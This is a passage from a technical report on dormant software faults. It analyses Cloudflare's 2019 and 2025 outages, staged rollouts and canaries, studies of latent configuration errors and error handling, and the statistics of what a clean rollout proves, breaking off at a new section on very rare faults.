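Graham-Cumming counts every small move the program makes as a step and gets 23 steps for `x=x`. The text `x=xx` takes 33 steps, `x=xxx` takes 45, and `x=` followed by twenty x's takes 555. All four figures fit the formula n² + 7n + 15, where n is the number of x's after the equals sign. By that formula, a thousand x's would take about a million steps.

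Text that doesn't match can take even longer, because the program has to try every division before it can rule out a match. Twenty x's with no equals sign take 4,067 steps. This is a particular problem for a firewall, since most requests are harmless and don't match most of its rules.

Ken Thompson published a solution in 1968. His method reads the text once and tracks every position in the pattern that the text so far could have reached. After the first `x` in `x=x`, the program could be in the first or the second `.*`. After the equals sign, it could also be in the third, which means the text already matches. The work grows only in proportion to the length of the text. After the outage, Cloudflare planned to switch within about a month to software that guarantees this.

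### Why the tests passed

Before Cloudflare released the rule, its test system sent a large collection of web requests through the firewall, including attacks it should block and harmless requests it should let through. The tests checked whether the firewall made the right decision, but not how much processor time it used.

Timing the tests would not have revealed the fault either. Cloudflare later checked the logs and found that the tests had taken no longer with the new rule than without it. The test requests were probably too short, or too few of them contained text that causes backtracking. To find the fault, a tester needed both to measure processor time and to use long text chosen to make the pattern slow.

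A few weeks before the outage, engineers had also mistakenly removed a protection that would have helped stop a regular expression from using too much processor time. They removed it during a rewrite meant to reduce the firewall's use of processor time. This left a dormant fault, which the new rule triggered. Even a very slow release of the rewritten firewall would probably have shown nothing wrong, because no rule in use at the time was bad enough to need the protection. A staged release of the new rule was a better opportunity to catch the fault.

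Cloudflare identified the firewall as the cause at 14:00 and decided to switch it off everywhere. This took until 14:07, partly because employees logged in to internal tools through Cloudflare's own products, which were down. Some had also lost access because they rarely used the control panel. Engineers then moved paying customers' traffic out of one city and tested the repair there, a more careful release than the original rule had received. They turned the firewall back on worldwide at 14:52.

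### A file over its limit: 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a program. The model bases its estimate on a list of features, which are characteristics of the request. A database query produced a new file of these features every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each file to its whole network.

The file normally contained about 60 features. The proxy, the program that handles customers' traffic, set aside memory in advance for up to 200. On 18 November the file exceeded that limit, as Prince (2025) explained the same day in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*.

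The cause was a change to the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the file retrieved the names of all the columns in a certain table without specifying which database the table was in. Until then, the query had access to the table in only one database. The new permissions also gave it access to the underlying tables in a second database, so the result included many duplicates. Prince says the number of rows more than doubled. If the usual number was about 60, it must have more than tripled to exceed 200.

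When the newer version of the proxy tried to load the file, it hit the limit. The code used `.unwrap()`, a Rust method that returns a result or crashes the program if there isn't one, so the proxy crashed and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. Cloudflare was still moving customers from an older version, which kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots therefore blocked real people too.

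The database change itself was gradual, which made the outage more confusing. At first, only part of the database had the new permissions. Every five minutes, the query ran on one part of the database and produced a file, which was bad only if that part had been updated. Each file reached the whole network within seconds, so Cloudflare's service kept failing and recovering as bad and good files arrived. Eventually every part had the new permissions and the failure became constant.

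ThousandEyes (2025), a service that monitors the internet from outside, instead attributes the fluctuation to some proxies still working with old files while others had already crashed on new ones. That may have contributed, but Prince's explanation fits better with how the entire system recovered at once.

Configuration errors don't usually correct themselves every few minutes, so Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack, as there had recently been a series of very large ones. By coincidence, Cloudflare's public status page also went down, although another company hosted it, and some engineers thought an attacker was targeting both. Engineers didn't stop the system producing new files until 14:24. They then replaced these with an earlier file, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, roughly three hours after the failures began.

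The gradual change to the database failed to contain the damage because the feature files built from its output went to the whole network. A canary limits a failure only if its output also stays within the canary. If Cloudflare had first sent each new feature file to one location, a bad file would have caused errors there immediately, while the rest of the network kept the previous file.

### A kill switch on the wrong rule: 5 December 2025

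Less than three weeks later, a second outage affected 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handled. It lasted about 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC (Cloudflare, 2025). ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) gives almost the same times, based on outside measurements.

Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a serious security flaw in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites. Its firewall examined only the first 128 kilobytes of each request's content. Engineers wanted to raise this to one megabyte so attackers couldn't hide anything beyond the limit, and released the change in stages.

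During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the new size. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch, which quickly disables a firewall rule that causes trouble. The kill switch used Cloudflare's global configuration system, which didn't release changes in stages, so the change reached every server within seconds.

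Each firewall rule has an action, such as "block" or "log". The test tool depended on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules and collects their results. Engineers had used the kill switch several times before, but never on an "execute" rule. In simplified form, the old proxy finished its work on such a rule like this:

```
if rule.action == "execute":
    rule.execute.results = saved_results
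```

Normally, running the rule creates `rule.execute`, and the second line stores the results there. The kill switch correctly stopped the rule from running, so `rule.execute` didn't exist. But the action was still "execute", so the second line ran and failed with an error because the object was missing. Requests to every affected website then failed, and visitors saw blank pages. The fault had been in the code for many years.

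Engineers could have closed this small gap in testing by setting up one rule of each type in a test system and turning each one off with the kill switch. The four actions Cloudflare mentions in its report would have needed four short tests, and the one for "execute" would have failed every time. Hochstein writes in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) that the company was "burned by a system designed to improve reliability". Engineers use such systems mainly in emergencies, so they are easy to neglect, and a fault may go unnoticed until the system is needed.

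Only customers on the old proxy who also used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules lost service. The new proxy, which had crashed in November, didn't have this fault. Running two differently written versions therefore limited the damage in December, which gives some support to the idea of separately designed backups. However, Cloudflare hadn't planned this as a safeguard and was partway through replacing the old proxy with the new one.

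### What happened to the promise of 2019

After the first outage, Graham-Cumming said engineers had already restored the missing protection against excessive processor use and inspected all 3,868 firewall rules for similar patterns. He said Cloudflare would also release rules in stages, as it did with other software, and send them everywhere at once only in response to active attacks. He believed that "such an outage will never recur".

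He may have been right in a narrow sense, since neither outage in 2025 came from a regular expression or a new firewall rule. The first came from a feature file for a machine-learning model, and the second from a switch that turned off a test tool. But both changes reached the whole network in seconds, as the 2019 rule had. In December 2025, Cloudflare admitted in *Code Orange* (2025) that it had not applied its staged process to configuration changes. The 2019 promise covered one type of data, but the underlying problem was that any type could take the same fast route.

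Cloudflare had had another warning that summer, when its public DNS resolver, 1.1.1.1, stopped working for most of its users for 62 minutes on 14 July 2025. A DNS resolver looks up the numerical addresses of websites, so for many people the whole internet seemed to be down. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to 6 June, when somebody mistakenly included the resolver's addresses in the settings for a new service that nobody was using yet. The mistake had no effect for 38 days. Then an engineer added an offline test location to the unused service. The network refreshed its settings, treated that location as the only one for the resolver, and stopped directing the resolver's traffic to any of the working ones.

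Neither change went through a canary. The June change would have passed any staged rollout because it didn't alter where traffic went. The July change caused trouble within minutes, so a test in a few locations would probably have exposed it.

Cloudflare already had a newer system that could release such settings gradually, but it was still running the old one alongside it. The company promised to speed up the move. In *Cloudflare and the infinite sadness of migrations* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), Hochstein points out that engineers rarely volunteer for migrations, because building a new system is more attractive than moving an old one onto it. Four months after Cloudflare's promise, another unstaged configuration file caused the November outage, and in December the company again had to explain that its planned improvements weren't finished. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* treats the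 December outage as a repeat of the one two weeks before, caused by a seemingly innocent global change.

### How fast a firewall rule needs to be

The argument for releasing firewall rules quickly is much the same as CrowdStrike's argument for releasing detection rules quickly. Website owners may need days to fix a newly published flaw, and a firewall rule protects all of Cloudflare's customers in the meantime. In May 2019, for example, Cloudflare quickly released a rule for a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, and soon saw a sharp rise in attempts to exploit the flaw.

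Yet none of the changes behind the three outages needed to arrive within seconds. The 2019 rule was in simulate mode, so it would not have blocked any attacks that day. The November file was a routine update, and the previous version was only a few minutes old. In December, the engineers released the urgent protection against the React flaw gradually, and used the instant system to turn off a tool that had no effect on customers. The speed of each release apparently depended on which system stored the setting, not on how urgent the change was.

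Cloudflare reached a similar conclusion, writing in December 2025 that near-instant changes are often useful but "rarely necessary". In 2019 it changed its firewall rules only about once every three hours, so a ten-minute canary would have fitted easily between changes, as it would have at CrowdStrike. Feature files arrive every five minutes, so a ten-minute test would leave most of the network two versions behind. Even that seems tolerable, and a test of one or two minutes would have caught the November file.

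Customers' own settings are harder to stage. Quicksilver distributed about 350 changes a second in 2019, and customers liked seeing theirs take effect immediately. If each change were delayed by ten minutes, about 210,000 would be waiting at any time. Most affect only one customer's website, so there is less reason to delay them. But Fastly's outage in 2021 showed that one customer's change can sometimes affect other customers.

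Emergencies still need a faster route, but a company has to define when engineers may use it. Cloudflare's 2019 procedure let non-urgent rules go out as quickly as urgent ones. A kill switch is a difficult case because it is meant to stop damage that has already begun. Trying it in one location for a minute would have revealed the December fault, but in a real emergency that delay would allow one more minute of damage.

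### The Fail Small programme

On 19 December 2025 Cloudflare announced a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small" and gave it priority over all other work. The company aimed to meet the programme's main goals by the end of March 2026. Cloudflare (2026) reported that the work was complete in a post by Jeremy Hartman dated 1 May.

The most important result is Snapstone, a system that rolls out configuration changes in stages, with monitoring and automatic rollback. It can handle a data file, like the one in November, or a single switch, like the one in December. Previously each team had to build its own method, and many hadn't.

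Cloudflare also changed its programs so that when they can't read a new configuration, they keep using the last version that worked. The company calls this "fail stale". If the November file arrived today, the proxy should reject it and keep using the previous list of about 60 features. If no earlier version is available, as might happen on a newly installed server, each program fails open or closed, whichever would do less harm. Bot Management fails open, so some bots would get through but websites would stay up.

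Keeping the last good file works only if the program can detect that the new one is bad. It can easily reject a list with too many features, but a list of the right length with the wrong features might load normally and give thousands of people the wrong score. The safeguard would not have helped with the December setting either, because that setting was valid and the error appeared only when the proxy processed a request. A staged release could catch both problems if somebody monitored the right metrics. To catch the wrong scores, they would need to track how many visitors the system classified as bots as well as how many requests failed.

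A program that falls back to an old file needs to raise an alarm. Otherwise, it could reject every new version for a week, and its defences against bots would slowly become outdated while the service appeared healthy.

Other parts of the programme are meant to limit a failure once it has started or to prevent faults in new code:

- Cloudflare is dividing some services into separate copies for different groups of customers. Workers, its service for running customers' programs, now receives each change on the copy for free customers first.
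- Engineers have backup ways to reach 18 important internal services. More than 200 people practised using them on 7 April 2026.
- A set of mandatory coding rules forbids `.unwrap()` in most code, and AI reviewers flag changes that seem to break the rules.

The second item addresses a problem that Cloudflare identified in 2019, when its engineers couldn't log in to their own tools. The same problem happened again in both outages in 2025. An exercise with 200 people is more convincing than another written procedure, but engineers will need to repeat it as staff and systems change.

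Cloudflare believes that its coding rules would have stopped both faults before release if it had enforced them earlier. That is plausible for the `.unwrap()` call in the new proxy. The December fault was many years old, though, so a reviewer would have had to catch it when somebody wrote it, or search the old code later.

Cloudflare's description of staged configuration refers to its internal changes, not to customers' settings. It also includes the words "in most cases", so some internal changes may still go out instantly.

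### Outages since the programme began

A change made for the programme caused its first serious test, before the programme was finished. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, which tells other networks to send it the traffic for those addresses. When a customer wanted to stop, an employee removed the block by hand. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that Cloudflare considered this manual work risky and wrote an automatic task to replace it.

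The task was supposed to request a list of blocks awaiting deletion. Its request included the `pending_delete` filter but left the value blank. The server treated the blank value as no filter and returned every block, and the task began to delete them all.

It started at 17:56 UTC and worked through the list gradually. By 18:46, when an engineer stopped it, Cloudflare had withdrawn about a quarter of the blocks (roughly 1,100 of 4,306). At that rate, it would have withdrawn the rest in less than two and a half hours. Customers' services on the withdrawn addresses were unreachable, and Cloudflare restored the last of them at 23:03.

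The gradual deletion limited the damage, but nothing checked the result of one deletion before the next began, so it wasn't a staged rollout. A rule that stopped the task after, say, 20 deletions in a minute would have helped, and Cloudflare has promised a safeguard of this kind. The company was still building a system to quickly restore earlier copies of these settings. Cloudflare's tests had covered a customer removing a block, but not the new task acting on its own.

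The February outage is weak evidence against the completed programme because the work was unfinished at the time. The record has been better since then, and in late October 2026 Cloudflare's index of outage reports listed no later outage that the company had caused. Smaller problems have continued. Network performance in North America was poor for about 10 hours on 1 July, according to IsDown's *Cloudflare is investigating issues with network performance in ENAM and WNAM, US* (2026). On 26 November, customers had trouble with the dashboard and related tools for managing their settings, but stored web pages and Cloudflare's security filters kept working, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026). Neither problem was a worldwide failure like those of 2019 and 2025, and the notices don't give a cause that would link either one to a configuration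 change.

Seven months without a worldwide outage is encouraging but weak evidence that the programme works. Cloudflare went more than six years, from July 2019 to November 2025, without losing most of its core traffic, even though it was still sending configuration everywhere at once. A better measure would be the number of bad configuration changes that Snapstone has caught at an early stage.

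## What the cases share and where they differ

The outages below differ most in what triggered the fault, how long it had been dormant and what ended the failure.

| Outage | Trigger | What went out in stages | Time dormant | Trigger to failure | Could a canary have shown the fault? | Did rollback help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, February 2012 | 29 February | Updates to the faulty program | Unknown | Immediate for new machines, 75 minutes for whole clusters | Only with its clock set forward | No, the earlier version had the same fault |
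| Cloudflare, July 2019 | A new firewall rule | Ordinary software, but not firewall rules | A few weeks | About 3 minutes | Yes, if it got the rule first | Engineers switched the firewall off instead |
| UK air traffic control, August 2023 | One valid flight plan | Nothing that day | Since 2018, or 2021 in the version that stopped | Under 20 seconds | Very unlikely | Nobody tried it, though the 2018 version could handle the plan |
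| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A rule that used field 21 | The sensor's code, but not its rules | 142 days | Almost immediate | Yes, if it got the rule first | It protected other computers but did not revive crashed ones |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A policy with blank fields | The code, but not the policy | 14 days | Seconds | Yes, if it got the policy first | Engineers used an off switch instead |
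| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A data file over its limit | Database permissions, but not the file | Unknown | Seconds | Yes, if it got the file first | Yes, an earlier file worked |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | High load on servers with many cores | The faulty update | Over three months | About 15 hours after the extra traffic began | Only with extra traffic | No, the fault was older than the recent updates |

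In four of the seven outages (CrowdStrike's, Google's and both of Cloudflare's), the company itself released the trigger, as data that went everywhere at once. A canary that received the data first would very probably have failed within minutes. In the other three, the trigger came from the calendar, from an airline, or from maintenance that happened to coincide with heavy traffic. In those cases, a canary could have shown the fault only if engineers had imitated the trigger.

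These seven cases are not a fair sample of dormant faults, because companies publish long reports about outages that affect millions of people, and rarely about a fault that a canary caught or that stopped a single server. The cases show how dormant faults get past a rollout, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Shared faults and routine changes

Spare copies gave little protection, because the trigger usually reached all of them at almost the same time. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage was an exception, since only one of its two proxies had the fault.

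Automatic repair made the Azure, Google and Microsoft 365 outages worse. Repair software is typically designed for cases where one machine has broken and the others are sound, so it restarts the broken machine or moves its work elsewhere. If every machine has the same fault, each repair can trigger it again.

Removing the trigger helped more often than restoring earlier code. NATS recovered by isolating one flight plan, Fastly by disabling one customer's settings, and Cloudflare by going back to an older data file. None of them had to repair the code first. When old software suddenly fails, engineers should look for new data and settings as well as new code. If the trigger is a date, though, they can't remove it.

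The people who make the change that triggers a fault often have no reason to know the fault exists. Someone who changes database permissions is unlikely to think about a memory limit in a web proxy, and whoever edited Google's quota policy may never have seen the code that read it. The change looks routine to the team making it, and the team that wrote the faulty code may not hear about it until the failure.

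### How common dormant faults are

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) cites industry reports that deployments and configuration changes are the most common trigger of cloud outages. These include both changes that fail immediately and changes that activate an old fault. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (Liu and colleagues, 2019) examines 112 serious incidents that software bugs caused at Azure between March and September 2018, about 40% of all serious incidents there in that period. The study sorts them by type of mistake, such as badly formatted data or wrong timing, so its categories don't show how long each bug had been dormant.

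A newer study suggests that load is an important trigger. *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems* (Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classified 156 severe incidents on a platform that runs language models for customers. About 60% began in the program that runs the models, mostly as timeouts or a shortage of resources. Only about two were categorized as rollout problems. But the study gave each incident only one category, so it may have counted a bad release that led to timeouts as a timeout.

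The closest thing to a direct count comes from a study of configuration errors. In *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016) studied customers' configuration problems at a large American storage company. They called an error latent if the system did not detect it at startup. Latent errors made up 47.6% of all the problems but 75% of the most severe ones, and took about 30% longer on average to diagnose than the others.

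In these cases the bad setting is the dormant fault, whereas at Google it was the trigger. One of the programs in the study, HDFS, stores files across many machines and can switch to a standby if its main server fails. A typo in the settings for switching to the standby has no effect until the main server fails. Then the standby can't take over, and nobody can reach any of the files.

Xu and colleagues also read the code of six widely used programs, focusing on 182 settings for functions such as backup, error handling and switching to a standby. They found that 37 of these, about 20%, could contain an error that no startup check would catch. The share ranged from 5% in the database MySQL to 39% in HDFS. The share would probably be lower for ordinary settings, because the researchers chose functions that programs seldom use.

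Their remedy is a tool called PCHECK, which simulates at startup what the program would later do with each setting, without changing any files or sending any data. It caught 29 of the 37 errors the researchers had discovered and 15 of 21 that had caused real failures. The second result, 71%, is the fairer test, because the first group had inspired the tool's design. On 830 configuration files from real users, PCHECK found 282 errors and raised three false alarms.

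PCHECK misses settings whose effect depends on a user's later request or on a command that another program will run. It also can't detect a setting that works but is unwise. *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration in Large Systems* (Hu, Huang and Huang, 2020) describes valid settings that make a system unexpectedly slow in real use. Checks for invalid values don't catch these settings, and they wouldn't have caught the customer settings that brought down Fastly.

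### How many conditions have to coincide

A program with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values, has 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to test. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) argue that testers rarely need to try them all, because most failures depend on only a few inputs at a time. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software.

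One of those studies covered 342 recalls of medical devices, of which 109 had enough detail to analyse. Testing every pair of settings would have revealed 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, over 70% of failures needed one or two conditions and none needed more than six. Some famous failures needed only one condition. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because its horizontal speed was higher than Ariane 4's, and the software could not convert the larger number.

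Testers can cover small combinations cheaply because each test includes many of them. For three switches, these four tests are enough to try every pair:

```
test    A      B      C
1       off    off    off
2       off    on     on
3       on     off    on
4       on     on     off
```

Whichever two switches you choose, all four combinations of "on" and "off" appear. Testing all three switches together would take eight tests.

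The reduction in tests is much larger for the program with 20 inputs. There are 4,845 ways to choose four of the inputs, and each choice has 10⁴ combinations of values, or 48,450,000 in total. Each test covers 4,845 of these at once, so in principle 10,000 tests could cover them all. Some overlap is unavoidable, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests would be enough in practice, a number that software can generate.

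The UK flight plan failure needed six conditions. A tester who treated them as six yes-or-no properties of a route would have needed at most 64 tests to cover every combination, whereas covering every combination of six inputs would take at least a million. The difficulty was thinking of the properties, such as whether a waypoint before UK airspace shared its code with one after it. Testers also have to divide large ranges into groups of values that they expect to behave alike, and if they put all the days of a year in one group, they may never test the 366th.

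The evidence is also biased, because it comes from failures that somebody noticed and explained. Faults that need ten conditions to trigger them may exist and still be dormant. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing combinations of four to six factors, but says such testing can't guarantee finding every defect.

The method is also weaker where the order of events matters, as it often does in large systems. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) studied 198 randomly chosen, user-reported failures in five programs for storing or processing data across many machines. Three events or fewer were enough to cause 90% of them. But 77% needed more than one event, and in 88% of those the order mattered, so a test with the right events in the wrong order would usually have missed the failure.

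A trigger that is rare in service may be easy to reproduce. Yuan and colleagues found that three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of the failures they studied, although most had occurred on large clusters. Unit tests could reproduce 77%.

### Code that handles errors

Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of these, an earlier problem had caused the program to report an error it should have survived, but the code for handling that error was wrong. Only 25% of the less serious failures involved faulty error handling. The study shows that faulty error handling can turn a minor problem into a major outage, but it doesn't show how often error-handling code fails, because it did not count the errors that programs handled correctly.

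Many of the mistakes were simple. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code did nothing useful, shut down the whole system for a minor error, or contained a note saying it was unfinished. One unfinished handler disabled a cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23%, any test that ran the faulty lines would have exposed the problem. The researchers wrote a program to search for the simplest mistakes, and it found 121 new bugs in nine systems without running any of those systems.

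Engineers can test such code with fault injection, which means causing an error on purpose, for example by disconnecting a machine or making a file unreadable. Fault injection suits faults that are triggered by a failure elsewhere. For instance, deliberately making HDFS's main server fail would reveal a bad setting for the standby.

Random injection can still miss a lot. The developers of Hadoop, the family of programs that includes HDFS, already had a fault-injection system, but it had missed the failures in the study. Yuan and colleagues recommend that testers instead pick a piece of error-handling code, work out what would make it run, and build a test that does so.

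However, in 34% of catastrophic failures, the programmer had not foreseen the situation. In one, a computer with faulty memory reported that almost every piece of data it read from HDFS was damaged. HDFS accepted the reports and marked good data as lost for everyone. A test with one damaged piece of data would have passed, because the code handled that case reasonably. Azure's repair system similarly treated a software fault as broken hardware in 2012.

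### What staged rollouts catch

Staged rollouts do catch many serious faults. Azure uses a system called Gandalf to decide whether a rollout should continue. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that the system caught 155 critical failures during eight months of use between January and November 2018. The failures, which included operating-system crashes and unexpected restarts, were in updates to the software on the servers that run customers' virtual machines. The system stopped 99.2% of the suspicious rollouts before they reached ordinary production regions.

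Azure makes hundreds of changes a day, so the main difficulty is working out which one caused a problem. Gandalf checks what software each affected machine recently received. A fault counts against a change that arrived before it and in favour of one that arrived afterwards, since a later change can't have caused it. Gandalf also checks whether the faults occur mainly on machines that have the change. It gives the most weight to faults within an hour of an update, and progressively less to those within a day, within three days and later.

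One part of the system analyzes data from the hour before and after each update and produces a decision in about five minutes. A slower part analyzes 30 days of data. In one case, the slower part linked crashes to a network update that machines had received 24 to 72 hours earlier, and stopped the update while it was still on canary machines.

Li and colleagues measure precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and recall, the share of real problems that Gandalf caught. For the updates above, precision was 92.4%. They report recall of 100% because no bad rollout led to a high-impact outage. For a second group of updates, to the services that manage customers' resources, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems. They report recall of 99.8% for this group, apparently by comparing the two misses with all of the roughly 1,200 deployments. By the usual definition,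 recall was about 95%, because Gandalf caught 37 of 39 real problems.

Neither figure can include a fault that was still dormant when the study ended. The 30-day window would have covered Google's fault, which activated after 14 days, and Fastly's, which activated after 27. By then the rollouts had finished, so Gandalf could only have helped engineers identify the release responsible. The faults at CrowdStrike and Microsoft 365 were dormant for much longer than 30 days.

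Gandalf can also flag the update that triggers a failure instead of the one that contains the fault. In one example, a faulty update deleted an important folder, which did no harm until a later update tried to use the folder and failed. Gandalf flagged the later update. Stopping that update still prevented further failures, but engineers had to look elsewhere for the mistake.

More recent work at Meta has focused on false alarms. KL and colleagues report that Meta reduced its false-alarm rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. One of its tools lets engineers try a proposed check on 30 days of past measurements, including known incidents. Engineers can see whether the check would have caught earlier failures, but they can't test it this way on a failure whose trigger has never occurred, because no measurements of that failure exist.

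Automatic monitoring seems to work less well for generative AI. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. One reason is that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Another is that Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service, and users were often the first to notice a bad answer.

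### Making rare code run during the canary

Engineers can make a canary more informative by running the new version's rarely used functions on it. Of the failures Yuan and colleagues studied, 58% required some service to start, and a few of those services start only after a system has been running for a long time. For example, the database HBase splits a table in two when the table grows past a certain size. A tester can order a split on the first day instead of waiting months for the table to grow.

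The same approach works for other occasional jobs. The web program Squid once hung for more than seven hours because a setting referred to a program that didn't exist. Squid needed that program only when it replaced its old log files, so the fault stayed dormant for days. If engineers had replaced the logs on one canary machine, they would have found the mistake before it caused the outage. They can test for faults triggered by heavy load by sending the canary extra traffic, and for faults triggered by a date by running a separate copy with its clock set forward.

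Tests on a live system can themselves cause failures. A canary given 50% more traffic may overload a database that ordinary customers also use. *FIRE* (2026) describes a platform that sends realistic traffic to new software before its general release. The platform isolates some of the services the software depends on, monitors others, and limits which machines the test traffic can reach. Running fewer tests, and only when a relevant part has changed, also reduces the risk.

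Even a thorough test of this kind uses only the data and settings that exist on the day of the test, so it would have missed Google's policy with blank fields. Deliberate activation works best with invented inputs and staged releases of new data.

### Limiting how far a failure spreads

Some precautions work even if nobody has guessed the trigger. A company can divide a service into separate copies for different customers, send data to one copy at a time, and stop automatic repairs when too many machines fail at once. Each can turn a worldwide outage into a local one.

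Dividing a system into separate copies is least effective against a trigger that reaches every copy by itself. Separate copies of Azure, for example, would all have reached 29 February together. Divisions can also fail, as those between Microsoft 365's regions did. One possible reason is that the copies still share something, such as a login service or a route for spare traffic.

Safeguards can also contain dormant faults, as Cloudflare's kill switch and the HDFS settings for switching to a standby did. Engineers need to trigger safeguards on purpose from time to time, preferably on a small part of the system, to check whether they still work.

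## How much a clean rollout can prove

If a fault activates on only one request in a hundred million, a canary may miss it by chance, even when its traffic is exactly like everyone else's. Basic probability gives the chance of a miss. It also shows that a clean record proves little about a trigger that could never have occurred in the canary's traffic.

### The chance of meeting a rare trigger

Let p be the probability that a single request triggers the fault. Each request then has a probability of 1 − p of missing it. If the requests are independent, so that one request doesn't affect the chance that another contains the trigger, the probability that n requests all miss it is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The canary therefore meets the trigger at least once with probability:

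```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Suppose p is one in a hundred million (10⁻⁸) and the canary handles ten million requests (10⁷). The formula gives about a 10% chance that the trigger occurs during the canary, so about nine in ten such canaries would find nothing. If the full service handles a billion requests a day, the trigger will occur about ten times a day.

That canary handles 1% of the traffic for one day. Having a 95% chance of meeting the trigger would take about 300 million requests, which is 1% of the traffic for a month or 30% for a day. If the rollout continues with 10% of the traffic on the second day and 50% on the third, the trigger will probably occur about six times before the final stage. But most of those will come on the third day, when a serious failure could affect half the customers.

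A rollout also catches a fault only if somebody notices the failures. Ten failed requests in a billion would be lost among ordinary errors, and would hardly matter. A trigger that rare matters mainly when a single occurrence can stop the whole service, as one flight plan did in the UK in 2023.

### The rule of three

Engineers don't usually know p. They have a clean record and want to know how high p could still be. The usual method is to find the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

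```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n
```

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when n ln(1 − p) is about −3. Because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, engineers who see no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

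The rule is common in medicine, where it dates back to at least 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial has liver failure, the true risk could still be as high as one in 1,000. The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 60 of the patients are over 80, the risk for people of that age could be as high as one in 20. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how long a trial lasted and how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

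Under the rule, if a canary with 1% of the traffic has no failures in a day, the full service could still have up to 300 a day. That limit falls to 60 if the canary gets 5% of the traffic, and to six if it gets half.

The UK system processed 15 million flight plans before it failed, so by the same rule the upper limit on its failure rate was one in five million plans. At the rate the system usually processed plans, that is one failure every 20 months. Almost five years without a failure therefore did not rule out a serious failure every couple of years.

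The acceptance tests for the 2021 version used just over 400,000 plans. If those had been a random sample of real traffic, passing the tests would have ruled out only failures more frequent than about one every 16 days. NATS nevertheless lists the system's testing among the positive outcomes in its final report, because it "provided assurance that the system was highly resilient". Testers did choose some of the plans for their unusual features, and one well-chosen plan can reveal a fault that millions of random ones would miss. In that case, though, the assurance comes from which plans they chose rather than how many they ran.

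### When more requests do not help

The formula fails if p changes over time or differs between customers. For example, a leap-day fault activates only on 29 February, so a canary that doesn't run that day has no chance of finding it, however many requests it handles. Setting p to 1/1,461, the fraction of days that are leap days, would wrongly give a canary with 10,000 requests a 99.9% chance of finding the fault.

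Customers' settings cause a similar problem. Suppose one customer in 10,000 uses a setting that triggers a fault, and 100 randomly chosen customers send the canary ten million requests. There is only a 1% chance that any of them uses the setting. If none does, they could send a billion requests without triggering the fault. Spreading the same ten million requests over 10,000 customers would raise the chance to 63%.

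For faults triggered by load, the useful unit to count is the busy period, because all the requests in one rush hour are handled under much the same conditions. Microsoft's email gateway handled an enormous number of requests between July and November 2026, but three months contain only about 65 working-day peaks. If those peaks had been independent and alike, the rule of three would have excluded only failures more frequent than about one a month.

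More requests, more varied requests and more time are therefore different improvements to a canary:

| Trigger | More requests from the same customers | More varied customers and settings | More time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare input that anyone might send | Helps | Helps | Helps, by adding requests |
| A setting that few customers use | No help | Helps | Helps only if a canary customer adopts the setting |
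| A date | No help | No help | Helps only if the canary is still running on that date |
| Heavy load | Helps only if they arrive fast enough | Little help | Helps if it includes a busier period |

Engineers may also be unsure whether their tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculates how much this doubt matters, using the example of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. In the worst case, the tests are so alike that a faulty program either passes them all or fails them all, so a million passes are no stronger evidence than one. If an assessor starts by assuming a 50% chance that the program has no faults and a 10% chance that the tests are correlated in this way, the most cautious calculation gives at most about 83% confidence that it has none, however many tests it passes.

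If the assessor is sure the program has some faults, additional clean tests can eventually reduce confidence in it, because a very long clean run may mean that the tests are repeating one another.

### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

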